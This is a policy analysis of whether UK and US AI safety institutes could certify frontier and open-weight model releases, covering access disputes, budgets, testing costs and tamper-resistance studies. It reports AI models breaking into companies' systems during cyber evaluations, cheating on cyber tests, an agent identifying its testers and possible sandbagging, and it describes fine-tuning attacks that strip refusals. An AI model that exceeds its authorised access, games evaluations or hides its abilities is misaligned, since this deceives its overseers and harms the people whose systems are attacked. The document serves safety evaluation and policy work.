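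The first was Anthropic's decision in July 2026 to halt external cyber evaluations of its models, which it later allowed to resume. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that versions of Claude had broken into three companies' systems during cyber evaluations. Pausing after such an incident can be responsible, but the decision was Anthropic's alone, and outside testers had no legal right to continue or to receive an explanation. A certifier in their position would have had to postpone its decisions, and unless release required certification, the developer could have kept releasing models in the meantime.

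The second interruption came from the American government. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before launch, although comparable American organisations had it. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the FT said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two refusals by Anthropic within a month, but other reports identify only Mythos 5.1. In a letter to MPs, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access and said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

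A likely reason emerged later that month. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior American official defended the request, saying that these were American companies and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic told UK AISI that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. This explanation is consistent with the request but does not mention it.

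Infosecurity Magazine wrote that Washington had "blocked" British access, but the other accounts describe a request, which a company can lawfully refuse. Anthropic seems to have complied with the request, three months after a Commerce Department order had taken its models offline.

On 12 October Narayan announced that UK AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear from the announcement whether British testers ever received Mythos 5.1. Asked how secure the access was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

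A statutory duty to provide models, backed by fines, might have ended the refusals of 2024, and a fixed testing period would have dealt with the late deliveries. But a statute would not have overcome pressure from Washington. If British law had required Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1 while the White House asked it not to, the company could have satisfied both by keeping the model off the British market, and UK AISI would still not have seen it. A British certifier of American models therefore needs an agreement with the American government as well as an Act of Parliament.

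### Before and after the weights are public

These disputes all concern models that companies run on their own servers. Once a company releases an open-weight model, the institutes can download the weights and test the model themselves.

| Model | What an institute needs from the developer | What its findings can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, before release | Consent to any access | The safeguards, the launch date and who gets the model |
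| Hosted, after release | Consent to test without safeguards; the public version is open to any customer | The safeguards, and whether the service continues |
| Open-weight, before release | Consent to any access | Whether the developer publishes the weights at all |
| Open-weight, after release | Nothing | The defences of likely targets, and decisions about later models |

An institute is better placed to test a model whose weights are public than any hosted model. Its staff can download the model, train away the refusals, use as much computing power as their budget allows and publish the results without negotiating over confidentiality. UK AISI tests open-source models where relevant to understand how abilities spread, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The US center likewise tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 once it was public. Such work can warn hospitals or banks about a new kind of attack.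 It also shows how long an ability takes to move from the best hosted models to ones that anyone can download, but it cannot undo the release.

Before an open model is published, an institute depends on the developer for access. That developer has less reason to cooperate than the developer of a hosted model, because it gains less from the testers' help. There is no sign that Z.ai has an agreement with either institute. White House officials told leading AI companies that the government planned to review only closed models, those whose developers keep the underlying code to themselves, according to three people cited in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. The plan leaves out open models, whose release cannot be reversed. The June order does not require that limit, because it defines a covered model by its cyber abilities and not by how the developer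 releases it.

One remedy would be a compulsory notice period, in which a developer would deposit its weights with the institute a fixed number of days before publishing them. A regulator could extend the period if the tests went badly. A short wait with a firm end would be easier to defend in an American court than an open-ended licensing requirement, though it would still be a restraint on publication. Britain's Parliament could enact the rule at once, but few of the developers who publish powerful models are within reach of British law. A rule that covered Z.ai would need the Chinese government's cooperation.

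## Staff, money and computing power

A notice period for open-weight models would help only if testers could finish before it ended, which depends on their staff and computing power. UK AISI has several times the money and staff of the US center, although most of the companies whose models UK AISI tests are American.

### Two budgets

In mid-2026 UK AISI reported funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy and operations teams. It also had priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public supercomputing. The £1.5 billion is the value of a national programme that other researchers also use, so the institute cannot spend it on other things.

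The Spending Review of June 2025 gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The grant was part of a £2 billion AI package that Highways Magazine says covers the four years from 2026-27, so the £240 million comes to £60 million a year if spread evenly. Mint's *AI oversight* lists the £240 million and the annual budget side by side, but they are probably mostly the same money. The Budget of October 2026 added £120 million for testing and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give a period for this, but if it covers three years, the institute will have just over £100 million a year.

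In November 2026 the Associated Press put the US center's budget at $10 million a year, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Sexton gives $15 million, citing the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. According to the institute's footnotes, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and the center also had a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Half the loan plus the appropriation makes $15 million. Fiscal 2026 and the loan period both ended on 30 September, so $10 million is now the better figure.

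The loan also explains why published comparisons with Britain disagree. At $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is about $88 million. That is nearly six times $15 million, which is the ratio in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It is between eight and nine times $10 million, which is roughly the AP's "one-eighth".

The center has 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, which cites Harvard's Kennedy School rather than an official count. The budget suggests that this range is about right. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and support. It adds 10 per cent for other overheads, then 18 per cent of the resulting total for contractors and computing. That makes about $455,000 per employee, so $10 million pays for 22 people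 and $15 million for 33. In October the White House was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to its own staff, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Those three would be a tenth or more of the workforce.

These few people do much more than test American models. The America First Policy Institute lists 15 tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center, including checking Chinese models for propaganda, writing standards for secure data centres and helping run hackathons. In April 2026 the center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and it has an agreement to support AI evaluation at the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, according to NIST.

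### What a better-funded center would cost

People who have estimated the cost of the center's work generally want to multiply its budget. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a defence think tank, called for this before Mythos Preview appeared. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger body with its own high-security computers.

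| Proposal | Budget for the US center |
|---|---|
| Obernolte's bill to write the center into law | $20 million a year |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| Institute for Progress, minimal version | $26 million a year |
| Institute for Progress, all tasks | $84 million a year |
| Center for a New American Security | $59.2 million |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million a year |
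| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | $100 million a year |
| Sexton | At least $100 million a year |

Sexton attributes his $100 million minimum to the America First Policy Institute, but that figure is the top of the group's range. None of these estimates is for a center that would approve or reject every new model. Sexton wants his minimum whether the center or private verifiers do the vetting, and the Institute for Progress estimated the cost of the tasks in the Action Plan, which are advisory.

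Obernolte also thinks the center needs close to $100 million. In June 2026 he offered an amendment to put that figure into his own bill, then withdrew it. He said it was not yet possible to know exactly what the center would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Two people close to the talks gave Transformer, a publication on AI policy, a different reason, which may also be true. They said a House rule stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, and the ceiling was $20 million.

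Hiring would be hard even with the money. The Center for a New American Security found that the best-paid AI evaluation job in NIST's 2025 budget request paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for a similar one. Federal rules cap most salaries at $195,200, and recruits from industry usually have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July 2026 that he wanted experts to come for "tours of duty". Temporary staff would suit research better than certification, where somebody has to defend a decision years later.

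### How many certificates, and how many testers

UK AISI tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. Its total had passed 30 by October 2025, so the yearly rate barely changed. The US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, 21 months after its first agreements, or about 23 a year. The two counts are not comparable, because the center may evaluate one model several times, and each evaluation may cover only one danger.

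Counts are also a poor measure of quality. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) argues that the center's credibility will depend on whether its assessments change what companies release. UK AISI seems to be ahead on that measure. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the US center found. But the companies wrote those documents, and the center had found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent a year earlier.

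The load under compulsory certification can be estimated from the releases of the five developers that have agreements with the US center: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Between January and September 2026, the first three released or announced at least nine major models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1; OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra; and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That is a rate of 12 a year. This is a minimum, since it leaves out Microsoft, xAI and all the smaller or updated versions that developers sell under separate names. Counting those could easily double the figure to 24.

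The staff time per certificate has to be a guess. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

1. Every counted model needs its own certificate, and no developer outside the five applies.
2. A team of 12 spends six weeks on each model. That is 72 person-weeks, or about 2,900 hours, which fits the "thousands of hours" that Anthropic says several organisations together spent attacking Fable 5's safeguards.
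3. Each tester gives 30 weeks a year to certification. The rest goes on leave, training and building new tests.
4. Each tester costs $455,000 a year, the figure derived above.
5. A retest after a material change takes half as long as the original test.

| Case | Testers needed | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 certificates | 29 | $13 million |
| 24 certificates | 58 | $26 million |
| 24 certificates, each with one retest | 86 | $39 million |
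| The same, but all tests take twice as long | 173 | $79 million |

Even the easiest case would take the US center's entire workforce and more than its appropriation. UK AISI could manage the third case only by giving up most of its research, including the research that produces new tests. The table also leaves out managers, lawyers and the officials who would make the decisions.

Releases also bunch together, so a certifier staffed for the average workload would have to make a developer wait. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched models in September 2026, and Google announced Argon on the last day of the month. Certifying three models at once with teams of 12 would take 36 people, or about 50 to finish within the 30 days that Trump's order allows.

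Officials could reduce their work by letting developers run most of the tests and repeating only a sample themselves, as Salvador suggested. Repeating a quarter of the tests would reduce the testers needed in the third case from 86 to about 22. Someone would still have to read all the evidence, which NIST's existing certification program has had trouble doing.

### The hardware for one open-weight model

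Testing an open-weight model properly means doing what a hostile user could do with the weights, which takes a lot of memory if the model is large. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes up two bytes, so the weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters fill 2.1 terabytes. A processor such as Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so at least 15 are needed to hold the weights. Fifteen would leave only 15 gigabytes for the text the model is working on, so in practice a tester would use 16, usually as two servers of eight.

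Retraining a model takes far more memory than running it. For every parameter, the computer also has to store a gradient, the correction calculated at each step, and usually two running averages of past corrections. With the averages at 32-bit precision, that makes 12 bytes per parameter instead of two.

| Task | Bytes per parameter | Memory | Processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a copy compressed to 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 terabytes | 4 |
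| Hold the full model | 2 | 2.1 terabytes | 15 |
| Retrain every parameter | 12 | 12.6 terabytes | 90 |

These figures are minimums because training must also store intermediate results. An attacker may not need the last row, because a common shortcut freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, which takes only a little more memory than holding the model. Testers would try that first, but a certificate meant to cover well-funded attackers would require them to try full retraining too.

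The computing cost is manageable for ordinary research. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, 96 processors cost about $207,000 for 30 days, while 16 cost about $35,000. Under the Institute for Progress formula, a center with $10 million would spend about $680,000 a year on computing, so one month of full retraining would use almost a third of that. Britain is much better placed because Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has more than 5,000 AI processors. A retraining job of this size would take less than 3 per cent of them.

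The shortage is worse for classified work. The America First Policy Institute reports that the US military's Central Command acquired 28 Nvidia H100 processors for its classified network in 2025, and that the command's chief data officer said he knew of nothing comparable on the Defense Department's classified networks. An H100 normally has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 28 of them would have just enough memory to hold the example model but would be far too few to retrain it. The US center's official task is to lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST. If its certificates depended on classified knowledge about weapons, it would need its own secure machines or time on another agency's.

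### How NIST certifies encryption

NIST already runs a program with all five parts of a release certificate. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which it has operated jointly with the Canadian government since 1995, checks the chips and software libraries that encrypt data. American federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive unclassified information must use validated modules, but companies can sell unvalidated modules to anyone else.

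The process works like this:

1. The company hires a private laboratory that NIST's accreditation program has approved.
2. The laboratory tests the module against a published federal standard, now FIPS 140-3, which sets requirements at four levels of security.
3. The laboratory sends its report to the program, where it joins a queue.
4. American and Canadian government reviewers read the report and send questions back to the laboratory until they are satisfied.
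5. The program issues a certificate for that version of the module, normally for five years, and can revoke it.

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program resembles the private-verifier proposals, except that government reviewers make the decision on each product. Its delays show that private laboratories do not remove the need for government staff. By 2023 and 2024, laboratory reports commonly waited more than a year before a reviewer opened them, and the whole process often took about two years. The move to FIPS 140-3 worsened the delays because laboratories and reviewers had to learn a new standard while companies hurried to replace certificates issued under the old one.

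NIST has tried several ways to shorten the queue. It automated the tests of encryption algorithms, so that a company's system now exchanges test questions and answers with a NIST server. It also started a project with industry to automate more of the evidence about whole modules. Automation worked best for algorithms because each test question has one correct answer, which is true of few questions about an AI model's dangers. In 2024 NIST also began issuing interim certificates, which got products out of the queue but rest on a shorter, less thorough review and last two years instead of five.

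Patches cause another difficulty because a certificate covers only one version. When a company fixes a flaw, the safer version may be uncertified. NIST has a quicker route for changes that only repair known vulnerabilities, but the program must still approve them. AI developers change their filters much more often. Anthropic trained a new one within weeks of the June order against Fable 5, and the old filter would have stayed in place longer if a certifier had needed to approve the new one first.

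Encryption modules can at least survive a two-year queue, because a good one stays useful for far longer than most AI models do.

### Whether money would follow a mandate

Supporters of certification reasonably reply that the institutes have the budgets of advisory bodies because governments asked them for advice, and that any legislature making their approval compulsory would have to pay for it. They add that delays would then hurt companies with a lot of influence in Washington and London, and those companies would demand more reviewers.

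Drug regulation supports this answer. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies for reviewing their applications. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers, and reviews got faster. The fee for a new drug supported by clinical data is now more than $4 million. At $4 million each, 24 model certificates would raise $96 million, close to what Obernolte thinks the center needs, and the expense would be trivial for the leading developers. The June draft of the Great American AI Act also included new funding along with new duties.

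However, the center's budget did not grow when the Action Plan gave it 15 tasks. Its fiscal 2026 appropriation was $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, FedScoop reported. The FRONTIER Act would create a new office with legal duties but no budget. For decades, customers have been required to use the encryption program, which charges them fees, yet it still built up a queue of more than a year.

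The administration could also have given the center more money without waiting for Congress. NIST has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress estimates that managers have discretion over roughly 70 per cent of it. Moving 2 per cent of the account would have more than tripled the center's appropriation.

UK AISI received its £240 million, and then another £120 million, without a mandate or any power over developers. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, called the increase "a welcome win" that the association's members had requested. Ministers' priorities seem to explain the institutes' budgets better than the institutes' legal duties do. A mandate might still raise the center's budget, but the American record gives no reason to assume that the money would arrive by the time the duty took effect.

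If a certifier lacks the staff to finish testing on time, the outcome depends on how the law treats a missed deadline. Under the 1938 drug law, an application took effect automatically if the FDA missed its 60-day limit. A similar rule for AI would allow the release of models that an understaffed certifier had not finished testing. If the law instead made developers wait, the queue would delay both safe and dangerous models, and companies would press for exemptions. Automatic approval might be tolerable for a hosted model, but the developer of an open-weight model should have to wait.

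## Whether tests can support a certificate for open weights

Requiring a developer to delay publishing a model's weights helps only if testers can use the time to predict what others could do with the model after release. That depends partly on tamper resistance, or how well the model's safeguards survive deliberate modification such as further training. Researchers now have a workable way to measure tamper resistance, but the safeguards they have tested so far are easy to undo.

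### How a tester would check a safeguard

Suppose a developer claims to have made an open-weight model useless to anyone planning a biological attack. A tester could check the claim in five steps:

1. Name the harm. "Helps with weapons" is too vague to test. The tester picks a particular ability, a harmless set of questions that stands in for it, and the score above which the model counts as dangerous.
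2. Fix an attack budget, meaning the data, computing power, time and skill that testers may spend trying to remove the safeguard. They write it down before they start, so that nobody can stop early after a pleasing result.
3. Try to remove the safeguard. The usual method is further training, but testers should try several methods and several settings of each, because a badly configured attack can fail however weak the safeguard is.
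4. Measure the ability that comes back. The testers ask the stand-in questions again and also check the model's general competence, since clumsy retraining can damage a model so badly that an attacker would have no use for it.
5. Compare the result with what people can get anyway. If another downloadable model already scores as high, holding this one back prevents little harm.

Researchers have no standard way of carrying out these steps, and studies that use different data, measures and attack settings are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) presents a software framework meant to fix this. It collects known attacks, tries many settings for each pairing of attack and model, and tests 21 open-weight models for usefulness as well as safety.

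### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Most safeguards are added after a model has learned dangerous material, and a little more training can bring that material back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) instead tested the approach of never teaching the material. Seven of the paper's ten authors worked at UK AISI, and the others included staff of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

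Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the same amount of text. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of keywords about dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a second program to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase, and removed only 4.96 per cent of the documents there. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

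As a proxy for the harm, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, against the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and scored another 1,076 without showing the model the options side by side. A certifier who had used the original questions could have mistaken good guessing for dangerous knowledge.

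Next the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the parameters). The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The filtered models resisted far better than models with safeguards that the researchers had added after training, and their general knowledge scores did not fall. Earlier studies had usually broken such safeguards within several hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, while the same training did not affect the filtered models.

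The filtered models had a different weakness. When given a passage containing the answer, as a web search might provide, they used it well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied passages. The best of these models would therefore have passed a test limited to further training and failed one that included both methods.

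O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attack budget was small in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data may be the bigger obstacle for attackers, because the creators of the biology questions and documents reported spending over $200,000 on them.

### What UK AISI found in 2026

UK AISI staff returned to filtering in October 2026, as seven of the twelve authors on a new study, and the result was less encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examined models that learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Biologists use these models for research, and developers usually publish the weights.

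The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering out these proteins made the models worse at predicting them but largely spared their other abilities, and the effect grew with model size. Further training on the missing data restored almost all the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing even for the largest models. In its own summary, UK AISI calls filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable".

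In the 2025 study, Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that one training run costs about $50 and that reversing that safeguard costs less than $100 for someone who already has suitable data. Even a cost ten times higher would not deter a serious attacker who had the data. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to recover the lost performance.

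The results from the protein models may not generalise far. The cost of recovery rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. The $80 also leaves out the cost of finding the data, though most of it is public in this field. But the researchers tried only one kind of attack, and cheaper ones may exist. They measured prediction scores, which nobody yet knows how to translate into a risk of harm. They conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that governments or developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

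*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, likewise describes filtering as slowing or deterring attackers without blocking them.

In both filtering studies, the researchers also trained an unfiltered version of each model, so they could measure how much ability had come back. A certifier of a commercial model would have no such version, and training one would cost as much as training the model itself. The certifier would have to judge the attacked model against a fixed score, such as the performance of human experts.

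### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers instead assumed that attackers would defeat the safeguards and asked how dangerous the model would then be.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general abilities. They then trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

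They compared the model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one biology test and did worse on all the others, and it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The copy trained for hacking barely improved. No version solved any of the simulated networks without hints, and the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per task to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level hacking challenges.

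OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached that level. The second was whether publishing the weights would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched the unmodified gpt-oss.

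SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of biotechnology, worked with OpenAI on four further biology tests. The retrained models did about as well as o3, and about three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio did not test two newer rivals, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, because they came out after it had finished. OpenAI also received comments on the study from several people and groups, and gave particular thanks to SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. Neither government institute appears in the acknowledgements.

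The comparison with rival models was uneven because OpenAI retrained only its own model. The rivals would probably have scored higher after the same treatment, so the study may exaggerate how much gpt-oss added. Comparing each model only with what is already available can also let small increases accumulate. If a certifier ignored any rise of up to five points, six releases in a row could add 30 points without a refusal. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also looking at the absolute level of danger.

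The study is also relevant to data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the cut. Labelling a model "filtered" on a certificate would therefore give readers little information unless the certifier also stated how thorough the filtering was.

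The three studies differ in what they could support:

| Study | What the researchers asked | Attack budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Does the safeguard hold? | Up to 10,000 steps, at roughly $50 a run | Held up well against further training, failed when attackers also supplied documents |
| Maiwald and colleagues | How cheaply can the lost ability return? | Up to 5,000 steps | Almost all of it returned, for under $80 |
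| Wallace and colleagues | How dangerous is the model without its safeguards? | Millions of dollars | Stayed below OpenAI's High level |

A certificate for gpt-oss would have been the easiest of the three to defend, because it would have rested on the model's limited ability rather than on a removable safeguard. That argument gets weaker as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued, even small open models could reach High.

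### What the institutes have tested on published models

Both institutes regularly test open-weight models, but mainly to find out how capable they are.

The US center, then still called CAISI, tested Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics when Moonshot AI released it in November 2025. In April 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks covering the same fields and abstract reasoning. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the leading American ones, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because the center chose its tasks in advance and included two sets that DeepSeek could not have trained on. The difference shows why a certifier should not rely on the developer's choice of tests.

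UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two Chinese models with older hosted ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. UK AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. That range slightly understates the gap for DeepSeek, which did worse on the simulated attack than a model seven months older that had not been among the best.

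Later that month the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The company had opened the hosted model to customers on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 browser vulnerabilities it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run.

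| Model | Tester | Gap or result | Did the report include a tamper-resistance test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US center | About 8 months behind, across five fields | No |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months behind on hacking | No |
| Kimi K3 | Both institutes | Well below the best American models on hacking | No |

The testers had little reason to attack the safeguards, which barely hindered them. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, and UK AISI's staff just asked again. No safeguard stopped Kimi K3 from attempting the offensive work. UK AISI made no special effort to bring out the models' full ability and said its results probably understate it slightly. In terms of the five steps, UK AISI measured ability with an attack budget close to zero. Its findings apply only to hacking.

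In an earlier exercise that came closer to testing modified models, UK AISI ran 20,000 evaluations of 14 models on long tasks that imitate fraud and cybercrime. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that the models gave little practical help, but that "uncensored" open-weight models posed more risk than closed models with guardrails. Tests like this show what an unguarded model can do for a criminal, but they do not measure how much work it took to remove the guardrails, which a tamper-resistance certificate would have to state.

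### What twenty failed attempts prove

Suppose a certifier makes 20 independent attempts to break a safeguard within a fixed budget, and all 20 fail. The true success rate could still be well above zero. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working, the chance that all 20 fail is

(1 − *p*)²⁰.

To find the largest success rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians usually set the probability of 20 straight failures, (1 − *p*)^20, equal to 0.05. This gives a 95 per cent upper bound of *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 per cent. A method that works one time in seven would still fail 20 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

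That is a high figure for open weights, because a single success can be enough. The successful attacker can post the altered copy, and everybody else can download it. If the rate really were 14 per cent, 20 attackers would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success between them. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of tests, with 100 attackers each trying once:

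| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on success rate | Chance that at least one of 100 attackers succeeds, if the rate is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | Almost certain |
| 20 | 14% | Almost certain |
| 59 | 5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

The right-hand column is a worst case, since the true rate may be far below the bound. Still, to rule out rates above 1 per cent, a certifier would need 299 failed attempts. At $50 a run, these would cost about $15,000 for a model the size of those in the 2025 study. If each attempt required a month of full retraining on a trillion-parameter model, at the $207,000 estimated earlier, the total would be about $62 million.

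Testers can learn more from each run by recording how much ability returns, not just whether the attack worked. O'Brien and colleagues did this in their four training runs. The scores barely changed, so their result is stronger evidence than the 53 per cent in the first row suggests.

The larger problem is that the bound covers only the attacks that the testers tried. Running one method twenty times from different random starting points gives almost no evidence about how another method would perform, and no statistical formula can account for a method that none of the testers thought of. O'Brien and colleagues likewise acknowledge that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case.

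A few successes leave wide uncertainty too. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at "The Last Ones", which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Repeated attempts can also be so cheap that an attacker who does not mind being noticed can afford to fail many times. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

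### Later methods and models that notice the test

Published weights stay the same while attackers improve, so a bound that was right on the day of the test can later become wrong. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Nobody can patch weights that are already public, so an institute could respond to a discovery like that only by changing the certificate.

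An attacker can also do more on the same budget as computing gets cheaper. UK AISI found that AI agents solve harder tasks when they can use more computing power. Attackers may need less skill over time, too. GovAI notes that undoing a filter has historically taken time and skill, and coding agents could plausibly supply some of both. A certificate based on what a team of specialists could do in 2026 might describe what one amateur with an agent can do a few years later.

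Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In April 2026 UK AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated computing environment. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators. The exercise did not show the agent changing its behaviour to pass a test. But a model that can identify its testers could in principle deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and get the same low score as a model that lacks the ability being tested.

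Sandbagging would also undermine the arithmetic above, because twenty failures would not be independent if the model had held back each time for the same reason. They might give the certifier no more evidence than one failure would. UK AISI has run an exercise comparing ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Testers of open-weight models have an advantage because they can train the model on correct answers, which often brings out an ability it was withholding. That works less well for the most dangerous tasks, where testers may not have the correct answers or may not want to write them down.

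Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model scores well by finding a shortcut to the answer, a certifier could refuse it even though it is less dangerous than it looks. OpenAI tried to prevent such shortcuts in the gpt-oss study by blocking websites that contained solutions to its hacking challenges.

### "Safe to release" or "withstood this budget"

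A certifier could conclude broadly that the model is safe to release, or report only what the testers did and found, and when. The narrower conclusion might read: "Starting in March 2027, three teams spent six weeks and $1 million of computing trying to restore this model's knowledge of the listed subjects. None raised the model's score on the named test above 40 per cent."

The tests support only the narrow statement. The broad one also depends on what future attackers will try, how much they will spend, and how much harm the regained ability would do, and nobody can measure those before release.

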